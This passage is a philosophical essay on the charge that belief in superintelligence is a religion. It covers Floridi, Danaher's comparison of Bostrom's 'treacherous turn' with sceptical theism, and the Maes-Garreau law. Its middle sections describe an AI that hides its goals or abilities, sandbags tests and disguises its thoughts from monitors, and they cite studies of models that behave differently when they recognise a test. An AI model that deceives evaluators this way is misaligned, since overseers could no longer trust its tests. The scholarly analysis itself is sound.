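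Floridi also says that Singularitarianism is ludicrously implausible and that it is irrefutable, "like all views based on faith". He jokes that believers prefer dates close enough to worry about but too far off for them to be around when the dates pass. An undated forecast can rest on evidence even though nobody can disprove it by waiting, as with geologists' belief that Vesuvius will erupt again some day. The charge of faith therefore depends on whether the believers have evidence, and Floridi does go on to discuss some of their reasons.

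### Possibilities and turkeys

Floridi says some believers retreat to the conditional claim that if a superintelligence appeared, we would be in deep trouble. He agrees, but adds that if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, we would be in even deeper trouble. Others say only that superintelligence is possible. He replies that a relative you have never heard of could have just died and left you ten million dollars. Supposing so involves no contradiction, but you would be foolish to plan on it. He contrasts this with the possibility that you will be ill tomorrow when you already feel unwell today.

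That distinction is good, and it counts against anyone who warns about superintelligence merely because nobody has proved it impossible. Chalmers and Bostrom gave further reasons. Chalmers, for instance, argued that people could eventually simulate a brain, which is a reason to think that human-level AI is more than logically possible. Floridi names Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as members of the church but does not discuss Chalmers's article or Bostrom's book.

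His next target is Moore's law. He borrows a joke from The Economist, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds in 2014. At that rate a turkey's weight doubles about every 72 years, and within 6,000 years turkeys would dwarf the planet. Floridi's serious point is that growth which looks exponential is often the beginning of an S-shaped curve. In the simplest curve of this kind, the growth rate at any moment is

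*r* × (1 − *x*/*K*),

where *x* is the present size, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate at the very beginning. When *x* is 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is still at 99 per cent of its original rate, so an observer would take it for exponential. At half the ceiling the rate has halved, and at the ceiling growth stops.

Past growth alone therefore cannot justify a forecast. But we also cannot infer from early growth where the ceiling is, and it might be well above human intelligence. We can dismiss the giant turkeys because we know something about the limits on turkeys, such as how much weight their legs can carry. Floridi mentions a limit on how small electronic components can get before they melt, but no comparable limit on intelligence. Like Smolin's objection, Floridi's works against Kurzweil but not against Bostrom.

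Floridi's main reason for calling true AI "utterly implausible" is that we have no idea how to begin engineering it, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. He infers that any concern about superintelligence is laughable. In 2015 this ignorance was a fair reason to doubt that such machines were close, but it didn't justify confidence that they were far away, because engineers sometimes get results before they understand them. Engineers built the language models of the following decade by training programs on enormous amounts of text, without first having to find out how the brain produces speech.

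In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass Turing's test within five years. Floridi bet against this forecast. He promised to eat a plate of aubergines, which he hates, if any program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, before 16 July 2018. He named a test and a date, as he wished the Singularitarians would. But the bet concerned only a five-year forecast, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2075 could have bet on Floridi's side.

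### The other church

According to Floridi, the AItheists argue that computers are only Turing machines, which only manipulate symbols according to rules, and that nothing that only does this can think, know or be conscious. They conclude that true AI cannot exist and that there is nothing to worry about. Floridi complains that they move the target whenever a machine does something new. He also thinks they overlook how much unthinking machines are changing people's lives.

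Floridi's example is the American philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution* in the New York Review of Books in 2014. Floridi says that Searle wrongly took him for a believer in true AI, and that he agrees with much of what Searle says.

He claims to stand between the churches because, like Turing, he considers the question "Can a machine think?" too meaningless to discuss. Yet he then says that true AI is logically possible but implausible, and that present machines are neither conscious nor intelligent. If the question is meaningless, so are these answers. It would be more accurate to call him a moderate AItheist who differs from Searle mainly in caring about what unthinking machines do.

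Calling both camps churches also shows how little the label proves. One camp says that true AI is coming and the other says that it can never come, so at least one is wrong, but the label doesn't help us tell which. Floridi uses it to say that people on both sides are dogmatic. Some surely were, but he hardly quotes any of them.

### Machines that succeed without thinking

The best part of Floridi's article is his account of the machines of 2015, which has nothing to do with religion. A phone could play chess better than a master, and programs could predict what people would buy, although in his view the machines were no cleverer than a toaster. He says they succeed because we have "enveloped" the world in devices and data until it suits them. A dishwasher does not need to understand plates, because engineers have designed a box in which racks, hot water and detergent are enough. Similarly,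 a route-finding program can rely on maps and signals that people have supplied.

He concludes that the serious danger is that people will misuse their technology and harm much of humanity and the planet, so HAL should stand for "Humanity At Large". He also calls the singularity a rich-world distraction from poverty, violence and environmental disaster. Chalmers had already answered that complaint by asking for only a hundred researchers.

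Floridi is right that machines can outperform us without thinking as we do, but this weakens his reassurance about superintelligence. If machines don't need understanding to beat people at chess, they may not need it to beat them at breaking into computers or designing better machines. Russell's worry about badly specified goals applies to such machines too.

The idea of enveloping suggests a better reason for optimism, since machines might fail wherever people had not prepared the surroundings for them. How far this still holds depends on the machine. Language models, for example, can handle ordinary prose that people wrote for one another.

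Floridi repeated the comparison with two churches in his later essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, and in 2022 he still called the singularity a distraction in the title of *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*.

### Suffering that seems to have no purpose

In *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) begins by saying that he does not want to ridicule anyone. He mentions the joke about the "rapture of the nerds" and the accusation of fideism by Bringsjord and colleagues, and distinguishes his aim from theirs. He grants much of Bostrom's case to examine a single step in it.

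That step resembles one in the debate about the problem of evil. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would presumably allow suffering only if it were necessary for some greater good or to prevent something worse. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn that dies in agony, unseen, in a forest fire. We cannot think of any good that required this, however hard we try. Rowe inferred that there probably isn't one, so such suffering is evidence against God's existence.

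Sceptical theists deny that there is probably no reason for something just because we see none. They argue that God would know far more than we do, so we should not expect to recognise God's reasons even if they existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* compares us to an infant who cannot evaluate its parents' plans, or a chess novice who cannot tell why a grandmaster made a move. An atheist could also accept this view, because it concerns only what we could expect to know if God existed.

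The same entry illustrates the principle with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and announces that it is free of germs. The doctor has no good reason to say this, because a contaminated needle would look the same. Not seeing something is evidence that it isn't there only if we would probably have seen it if it were.

### The treacherous turn

Danaher found the same kind of reasoning in *Superintelligence*. An obvious objection to the claim that superintelligence is dangerous is that engineers can test an AI before they release it. They could keep it in a "box", an isolated environment that simulates the real world, and let it out only after it has behaved well many times.

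Bostrom replied that an AI with dangerous goals would also behave well in the box if it was intelligent enough to realise that this was how to get out. It would reveal its goals only once it was too strong for anyone to stop. He called this change in behaviour the treacherous turn. The AI's goals need not change at that moment, since it could have intended the same thing from the start.

In Danaher's terms, such an AI could "play nice" by hiding its aims or "play dumb" by hiding its abilities. Bostrom suggested that it might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid alarming its programmers. He also imagined an AI that lets the engineers destroy it because it expects them to build a similar one with similar goals.

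The two arguments run in parallel:

| Step | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief | A perfectly good God exists. | A superintelligence could destroy humanity. |
| 2. Objection | Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none. | An AI that keeps passing safety tests seems safe, so it probably is. |
| 3. Difference in knowledge | God knows far more than we do and may have reasons we cannot see. | The AI may plan further ahead than we can and may know that we are testing it. |
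| 4. Consequence | Suffering could seem pointless to us even if it had a purpose. | The AI could pass our tests even if it were dangerous. |
| 5. Conclusion | We may not infer that the suffering is pointless. | We may not infer that the AI is safe. |

Danaher acknowledges some differences. God is supposed to have unlimited knowledge and power, whereas a superintelligence would only have much more than we do. God is also supposed to have created everything, so anything we observe could be evidence of God's intentions, while we would see an AI only in the situations where it operates. Finally, the theist rejects an inference from apparent evil, while Bostrom rejects one from apparent goodness.

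There is also a difference in the first row. The theist is defending the claim that God exists, but Bostrom needs to defend only the claim that a disaster could happen, which takes less support. However, the treacherous turn gives us no reason to think that any particular AI is dangerous, just as sceptical theism gives us no reason to think that God exists. Bostrom has to rely on his other arguments for that, including the one about instrumental convergence.

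### The costs for learning from experience

Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to doubt about much more than God's reasons. If you found a child tied to a tree in a forest, bleeding badly, you would normally help at once. But if any suffering might serve a greater good that you cannot see, then for all you know, helping would do more harm than good. A God with hidden reasons for allowing suffering might also have hidden reasons to lie in scripture. McBrayer (2015), in *Sceptical theism*, lists moral paralysis and a more general scepticism among the usual criticisms, though sceptical theists have replies.

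Danaher argues that the treacherous turn has similar drawbacks, though only for what we can learn about AI. If a machine can play dumb, one may already be doing so, and he suggests that IBM's Watson or Google's self-driving car might be biding its time until people give it more power. Bostrom allowed that an AI might briefly fail to hide its first thought of deceiving people. But he added that it might quickly hide the evidence, and in 2015 nobody was looking for such a moment.

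Even good results would not show that an AI would be good for humanity in the long run. If an AI cured diseases for ten years, the patients would really have benefited, but the AI might have been curing them to win our trust.

From these costs Danaher draws two conflicting arguments. One is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects an idea because of its absurd consequences:

1. We ought to abandon or revise any idea that commits us to absurd beliefs.
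2. The treacherous turn commits us to absurd beliefs.
3. So we ought to abandon or revise it.

Danaher supports the second premise by comparing Bostrom with David Hume, who pointed out that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume's logic is correct, but we rightly ignore the doubt in everyday life. Danaher thinks people who debate AI risk may have an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning that they let a scenario influence their decisions merely because it is possible. Floridi had made the same complaint with his example of the unknown relative and the ten million dollars.

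The other argument is that, if we accept the treacherous turn, Bostrom should be even more worried. On this view, if we cannot predict how a superintelligence would reason or tell when it is deceiving us, we should stop all AI research and hope that no machine has already crossed the threshold. Danaher does not choose between the two arguments.

The writer Kaj Sotala objected that we know enough about how existing systems work to be fairly sure none of them is secretly plotting. In a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher conceded that he had pushed the point too far. He still thought people trying to build a superintelligence could easily cross the threshold without noticing, because they would not know what to look for.

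### What a passed test shows

The comparison with Hume makes Bostrom's doubt look more extreme than it is. A dangerous AI would gain a great deal from making us trust it, but there is no such motive behind the sunrise. In September 2015, a month after Danaher's article came out, Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Anyone who had suspected this would have been doubting one kind of test for a specific reason, not experience in general.

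Tests can also remain useful when some AIs can cheat. Suppose engineers build 100 AIs, of which 80 are safe, 15 are dangerous but unable to hide it, and 5 are dangerous and very good at hiding it. Thorough testing exposes the 15. Of the 85 that pass, 80 are safe, so passing raises an AI's chance of being safe from 80 per cent to about 94 per cent. More tests of the same kind cannot raise it further, because the 5 deceivers pass those as well.

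On these figures, testing teaches us something, but no amount of it would make us certain. How confident it can make us depends on how common the deceivers are. Someone who assumes that they are common just because nobody can rule it out is using the low standard that Danaher complains about. Bostrom therefore needs some reason to think that deception is reasonably likely, at least in very capable machines.

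The practical consequences are also less severe than in the religious case. A person who finds the bleeding child has no safe choice, because either helping or walking away might be a terrible mistake. People who distrust an AI can still act by delaying its release or limiting what it controls, though they may lose years of medical progress. They can also distrust machines in proportion to what the machines can do. A program that only plays chess deserves less suspicion than one that can write software and use the internet, so we need not choose between ignoring the treacherous turn and shutting down all research.

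If the reductio succeeded, it would restore confidence in testing as a safeguard. It would not refute the claim of danger, because engineers might still skip the tests or design them badly. It would also have no bearing on when superintelligence will come.

### Looking inside the machine

A defender of Bostrom can reply that the treacherous turn is a specific mechanism, while sceptical theism appeals to God's reasons, which nobody can specify or examine. To deceive its testers in this way, an AI must have a goal that they would object to, recognise the test and behave differently because of it. Researchers can look for each of these, and they can examine the machine's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour.

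There is now some evidence about the last part of the mechanism. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less inclined to say that it was in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in some cases the altered model was more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. This suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test.

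The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another experiment in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. Altering a model's internal activity can also damage it in other ways, which makes such results harder to interpret. A model that behaves better in a test may have no long-term plan and may only have learned during training to be cautious in situations that look suspicious. Still, Anthropic's result counts against the assumption that an AI will behave the same way in use as in testing, and it weakens Danaher's charge of absurdity.

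Measuring a model's internal activity can also reveal information that is missing from its answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. A simple measurement of that activity distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance in all six, although no model showed signs of suspecting a test in more than about 6 per cent of its answers. The measurement may partly have picked up differences in subject between test questions and ordinary chat. Recognising a test also does not mean that a model is scheming to pass it.

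Testers already face a milder version of the problem Danaher described. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model's output included too many remarks that it was being tested. The evaluator concluded only that the model's good behaviour was poor evidence of alignment, not that the model was treacherous.

Bostrom anticipated the idea of looking inside an AI, and wrote that a sufficiently intelligent one would realise that programmers might be monitoring its thoughts and would adjust them accordingly. This may be true of some future machine, but here his argument comes closest to sceptical theism. If a clever enough deceiver would pass any inspection, then no inspection can reassure us. The reply that we can study the mechanism is therefore strong for machines that cannot disguise their workings, but much weaker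 for the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind. This weakness matters less if machines improve gradually, as Thorstad expects, because researchers will then have a chance to catch clumsy deceivers and learn from them before there are any skilful ones.

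## Whether a likeness to religion counts against a belief

Danaher noticed that a step in Bostrom's reasoning resembled a piece of theology, and then asked whether the step was any good. Many other critics went straight from the resemblance to the verdict. With its missing premise supplied, their argument runs:

1. Belief in superintelligence is like a religion.
2. If a belief is like a religion, it is probably false, or at least unjustified.
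3. So belief in superintelligence is probably false, or at least unjustified.

Hardly anyone states premise 2, and few critics would defend it as it stands, because a belief might resemble a religion by accident. Critics need to say why the likeness is damaging, and their answers are different arguments. Some say the belief descends from religion, some that people hold it out of hope or fear, and some that prophecies of this sort have always failed.

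### Descent from religion

1. Belief in superintelligence descends from Jewish and Christian teaching about the end of the world.
2. Beliefs that descend from religious teaching are unjustified.
3. So belief in superintelligence is unjustified.

Geraci made premise 1 plausible without proving it. Premise 2 is an example of the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe with no beginning, suspected that scientists liked such theories because of the Book of Genesis. Some may have, but in 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation coming from every part of the sky, as one would expect if the early universe had been hot and dense. Hoyle's rival theory could not easily explain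 it. The measurements were equally good evidence whatever had first attracted people to the idea.

The origin of a belief does sometimes matter. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you found out that somebody had once slipped you this pill, you ought to stop trusting your belief until you had looked the battle up, even though the belief is true. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Guy Kahane gave it a general form in 2011, which in slightly simplified wording is:

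1. A certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process does not track the truth, so it could easily have produced the belief even if the belief were false.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

A debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy by specifying what is wrong with the belief's origin. It still doesn't show that the belief is false, and it applies only while the person has no other grounds for it. If a pill makes someone believe a claim about a battle, and they then read three good histories that support the claim, they have reasons that the pill did not supply.

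To debunk belief in superintelligence, a critic has to show that a religious inheritance keeps people believing, not merely that it gave them the idea. One test is what believers do when an argument fails. Yudkowsky gave up his early date and the reasoning behind it, whereas Kurzweil kept his theory of personal identity after admitting a problem he could not solve. A debunking argument therefore looks more promising against Kurzweil's hope of living on as a computer file than against Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion, whose premises anyone can examine without knowing where he got them.

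### Hope and fear

1. People believe in superintelligence because they hope for rescue or fear for their lives.
2. Hope and fear do not track the truth.
3. So their belief is unjustified.

This is already a debunking argument, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. In 2011, the day before the date a preacher had announced for the Second Coming, First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* asked whether "the same impetuses" were behind both beliefs, and listed the hope of defeating death among their similarities. Proudfoot's use of terror management theory is a more scientific version of the same idea.

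Sigmund Freud argued in *The Future of an Illusion* that religion is an illusion, by which he meant a belief that a wish plays a large part in producing. He added that illusions need not be false. For example, a girl of modest family may believe that a prince will marry her, and this occasionally happens.

The argument also holds only if people believe *because* they hope or fear, and don't merely feel hope or fear about what they believe. Someone who hears a smoke alarm may be terrified of a fire, but the alarm caused the belief that there is one. Almost anyone convinced, on any grounds, that a machine might kill everybody would be frightened.

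In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan, who had called the singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy, asked Yudkowsky why that charge was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky replied. In his view, what happens when a machine begins to improve itself depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapists whatever those facts are, so their escapism is very weak evidence about the facts.

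He is right about the event but too quick about the forecasts. Most people cannot judge an argument about algorithms and have to rely on somebody who can, so the expert's motives matter. Evidence of wishful thinking would be a good reason to give less weight to a forecaster's judgement, but it would matter much less for an argument that readers can check.

### Do forecasters expect rescue just before they die?

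Whether believers are thinking wishfully is a question for research, but critics have mostly answered it from impressions. One such claim did get a proper test. It originated with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who noticed that several of her male colleagues expected to escape death by uploading their minds. For a 1993 talk in Austria, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later reported that Maes had plotted each predicted date beside the year in which the predictor would turn seventy, and that the two matched in every case.

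Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned her observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). The law is named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar. Kelly proposed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. With a researcher's help, he gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find. In half of them, the event fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to 100.

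Half is not a majority, and 100 years is a generous estimate of a lifespan. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he expects the singularity. That date is within his lifetime by Kelly's measure but 27 years too late by Maes's.

Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they predict that whatever they can imagine will happen before it. This explanation doesn't depend on wanting to live forever. He noticed that forecasters had also assigned to about 2040 other great changes that nobody expects to save them from death, including the peak of world population and the moment when China's economy overtakes America's.

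Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the writer Kaj Sotala, who later objected to Danaher's article, ran the test in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, MIRI's name at the time, had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving if the forecaster gave probabilities.

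For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the year the forecaster would die and compare it with the predicted year. Under Maes's pattern, the differences should cluster around zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, were within five years of zero in either direction. If the differences were spread evenly over sixty years, for example, about one in six, or 17 per cent, would fall within that ten-year range by chance. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the data did not support Maes's pattern.

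Their test was stricter than Kelly's law. A forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits Kelly's law, which requires only that the date come before death, but fails the test because the date is too early. However, Kelly's version is nearly useless as a sign of wishful thinking because, as Armstrong and Sotala also found, forecasters often say that AI is about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Anyone under fifty who does the same will probably name a date within their own lifetime, however they feel about death.

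The habit of predicting that AI will arrive in about twenty years may show a bias other than a religious one. Armstrong and Sotala report one explanation, that a date twenty years off is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant to embarrass the researcher before retirement. This would be a good reason to distrust such dates, but the bias would have more to do with careers than with salvation, and one would expect it in any field that has to attract money.

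Both men worked for institutes that took superintelligence seriously, so they may have welcomed the finding they reported under the subheading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured". But their other findings did not help their side. They found that experts disagreed by decades, and that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like the 15 predictions that had already failed. They advised readers to become dramatically less certain about any date for AI.

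AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* looked at a later version of the same data in another way. If people expected AI at the end of their own lives, a thirty-year-old would predict it in about fifty years and a sixty-year-old in about twenty, so predicted waiting times would fall steeply with age. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation. The data show no sign of the expected pattern, though some other effect could be hiding it.

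Neither analysis quite addresses Maes's point, because her colleagues were predicting uploading, which would save them from death, whereas human-level AI would not save anyone directly. AI Impacts accepts that the law might hold for uploading or the singularity, and suggests also checking whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner. Present evidence does not support the charge of wishful thinking about dates for AI in general, but the charge has not been tested on people like Maes's colleagues, whom it fits best.

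There are signs of other biases. People who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do most of what people can) is near are more likely to work on it. In AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median AGI researcher expects human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that field. Futurists are about as optimistic as AGI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. But people who study a subject may also know more about it, and the figures don't show whether the researchers' optimism comes from enthusiasm or expertise. The field's pioneers seem to have been unusually hopeful. AI Impacts (2015) found that the six oldest forecasts all predicted a wait shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time.

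In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted the largest recent survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 researchers and checked whether some groups had been more likely than others to take part. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a similar survey the year before. Their life expectancy had not changed by thirteen years in that time, but ChatGPT had been released. The researchers may have overreacted to it, but that would be a different mistake from choosing a date because it fell within their own lifetimes.

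### Prophecies that have always failed

1. Belief in superintelligence is a prophecy that a new world is coming.
2. Every earlier prophecy of this kind has failed.
3. So this one will probably fail too.

This version of the argument is that the belief is probably false, and it doesn't depend on anybody's motives or sources. The LessWrong contributor taw argued this way, giving the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world" a success rate of 0 per cent. Thelot similarly introduces the fear of superintelligence alongside a list of dates when people expected the apocalypse.

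Forecasters call this method the outside view. They ignore the details of the present case and ask how similar ones turned out, which can work very well. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, his reply to taw, describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who planned exactly when and where they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a finishing date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, and they would have predicted this more accurately by asking when they had finished last year.

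Yudkowsky argued that past years' shopping can predict this year's because the cases are so alike, and that nobody has a similar set of cases for superintelligence. Taw compared superintelligence with failed prophecies. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can answer with a class that favours its own conclusion.

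The problem was familiar before LessWrong existed. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 exchange on a futurists' mailing list, one participant suggested collecting every prediction of an unprecedented event and counting how many came true. Another replied that if a class is not immediately obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'".

But some reference classes are better than others, and a good one contains predictions that people reached in similar ways. The visions in the Book of Daniel and Chalmers's argument about brain emulation were reached in very different ways. Earlier forecasts of human-level AI are a much better comparison for the date claim. The 15 failed forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's data are stronger evidence against Kurzweil's date of 2045 than any number of failed predictions by preachers, and a critic can use them without an analogy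 to religion.

The claim that superintelligence endangers humanity is hard to judge by the record of past prophecies, because nobody would survive to look back on a correct prophecy of human extinction. The record would consist entirely of failures even if the risk had been high all along. A critic would learn more from prophecies of lesser disasters, since survivors could check whether those came true.

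Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, argued from the outside view in a 2016 talk excerpted by (Roughly) Daily. He asked his audience to imagine people who make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming, but who also wear funny robes and beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Even if you can't refute them, Cegłowski said, you know from experience that this is a cult.

Cegłowski's advice to distrust odd people is sensible for someone who has to decide without being able to check the argument, since a clever person can quickly be persuaded of nearly anything. But it includes no statistics. *Taboo "Outside View"* objects that "outside view" has drifted from its original meaning, a comparison with the record of similar cases, and Cegłowski's use of the phrase is a good example. Some believers in the singularity do behave oddly, but Chalmers published his argument in a philosophy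 journal and answered his critics.

### How much the likeness is worth

Rejecting premise 2 in all its forms would not make the likeness worthless. It could still be evidence, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how to measure its worth. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

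All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that someone who has never heard the comparison with religion gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving within a century, which is odds of 1 to 4. This person then learns that the belief looks like a religion: it features a godlike being, a transformed world and excited followers. Suppose the belief would look like this with a probability of 60 per cent if superintelligence is coming, and 90 per cent if it isn't, because a false belief is more likely to need that kind of appeal to survive. Then

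odds afterwards = 1/4 × 0.6/0.9 = 1/6,

and odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of about 14 per cent. The likeness has lowered the estimate by six percentage points.

A harsher critic could choose other numbers. The table shows the effect of different assumptions on someone who starts at 20 per cent.

| How much likelier the likeness is if superintelligence is not coming | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
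| No likelier | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 14% |
| 3 times | 8% |
| 25 times | 1% |

To get down to 1 per cent, the critic would have to say that if superintelligence were on its way, belief in it would look religious at most 4 per cent of the time. That is very hard to accept, because much of the resemblance comes from the subject. A machine far more capable than people would be a powerful being that changes the world, so even the most sober forecast of it would sound a little like the Book of Revelation.

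The idea of a very capable machine explains only some of the likeness to religion. It does not imply that the machine will raise the dead or make everyone blissfully happy, so the likeness should count for more against these claims of salvation than against the rest of the story.

The resemblance also counts as evidence only once. Geraci, Lanier and Floridi pointed to much the same resemblance, so a reader who lowers the estimate after each of them is counting it three times. Other evidence can easily outweigh it. If researchers made a discovery that would be ten times as likely in a world where superintelligence is coming as in one where it is not, the estimate would rise from 14 per cent to more than 60.

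### What the accused replied

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responded to the writer George Gilder, who had described Kurzweil's ideas as offering a substitute to people who had lost their religious faith. Kurzweil acknowledged similarities but said he had not been looking for a new faith and had begun studying technology trends to time his own inventions.

Kurzweil's reply partly answers the charge about motives. An inventor who misjudges the market soon finds out, and quick feedback of that kind makes experts reliable. But Kurzweil could get such feedback only about products a few years away, not about an event forty years in the future. His reply also makes the same mistake as the charge about descent, which is to judge whether a belief is true by where it came from.

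Others rejected the label. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* replied to the novelist William Gibson that the singularity is, if anything, atheist, because people will use science to create the powers that believers only imagined in God. This is a poor defence, because promising to make a god's powers real confirms the comparison with religion.

Yudkowsky replied by separating the claims grouped under the word "singularity". He told Horgan in the interview that he had stopped using the word because it had too many incompatible meanings. He rejected Kurzweil's use of Moore's law, his predicted merger of humans with machines and his confidence that things will go well. When Horgan asked about his chances of becoming a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky objected to the cyborg part, because every added detail makes a story less probable, though it may make it sound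 more plausible. His wife, Brienne, said that being asked whether she believed in the singularity was like being asked whether she believed in robotic trucks. She confidently expected both driverless freight and an intelligence explosion, but was less sure of the other ideas people associate with the singularity.

That is a good reply to critics who treat the intelligence explosion, salvation and a predicted date as a single creed. But it doesn't show that the explosion claim is well supported. Justifying Brienne's confidence in that claim would take the kind of evidence that Thorstad found missing.

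*Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (Cannon, 2011) responded to a writer in *H+ Magazine* who feared that religious language would stop people from taking the singularity seriously. Lincoln Cannon, then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, agreed that the singularity is not in itself a religion, but he saw no harm in a religious reading of it. He rejected blind faith and recommended faith in the sense of a trust that reflects both how little we know and how far we can shape the future.

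Cannon therefore rejects the assumption behind all three versions that resembling a religion is a fault. If critics have found his kind of faith, it is close to the attitude of Vinge's planners, who prepare for several futures without being sure of any. However, his main argument for the religious view is that nothing motivates people more, which may be true, but false beliefs can motivate people too.

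### Faith in human uniqueness

Some of those accused of holding a faith made a similar charge against their critics. Anissimov suspected that critics begin from a feeling that humans are special. Cannon (2007) reports in *TransVision Thursday Keynote Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil wondered at a conference why some people resist the idea of accelerating change, and suggested that the idea might threaten their ways of coping with death, so that they rationalise dying instead.

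This is the argument from hope and fear applied to the sceptics instead of the believers, and it is no better. Some people would defend death as natural whether or not technology could prevent it. The argument also doesn't apply to many sceptics. Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach the human level, and Armstrong and Sotala doubted the forecasters' dates without mentioning the human soul.

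A more useful way to challenge belief in human uniqueness is to ask what we should expect to see if it were true. Yudkowsky compares this to checking for goblins in a closet, where it makes more sense to open the door than to reflect on what sort of person believes in goblins. He told Horgan that if human intelligence were close to a natural limit, chess programs should have had trouble improving once they reached the human level, and they didn't. He added that nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light. Since the brain's hardware is so far from the physical limits, he sees no reason to think its software is close to them.

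Thorstad's chess figures count against an intelligence explosion, but they are compatible with Yudkowsky's point. Programs met no special barrier when they reached the level of the best human players, which counts against human uniqueness, at least in chess. Both arguments rest on evidence about machines, not about the character of the people arguing.

### The charge since 2025

The comparison with religion remains popular. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk to new readers and quoted his phrases "Religion 2.0" and "nerd Apocalypse". It also quoted arguments that have nothing to do with religion. Cegłowski argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can just increase, and observes that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier. He also compares AI risk to string theory, saying that experiments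 can test neither. That was a fair complaint when he gave the talk, but researchers have since begun to test whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* presents intelligent people's discussion of vengeful future gods as less surprising than most people find it, because humans have always lived in relationships with gods, angels and spirits. This traces the belief to a general human habit rather than to Revelation. That habit might help explain why the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't show which of the things they imagine exist.

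Horgan (2025) was still making the charge seventeen years after his first article on the subject. In *The Singularity Cult*, he recalls debating Kurzweil before hundreds of believers in 2008, when he regarded the singularity as a harmless joke. He no longer finds it funny, because ChatGPT surprised him and because some of the richest men in the world now hold some version of the belief and the American president listens to them. His charge that the belief is religious concerns believers' motives. Singularitarians, he writes, "are too smart to worship God, so they worship tech", which they expect to let them live forever.

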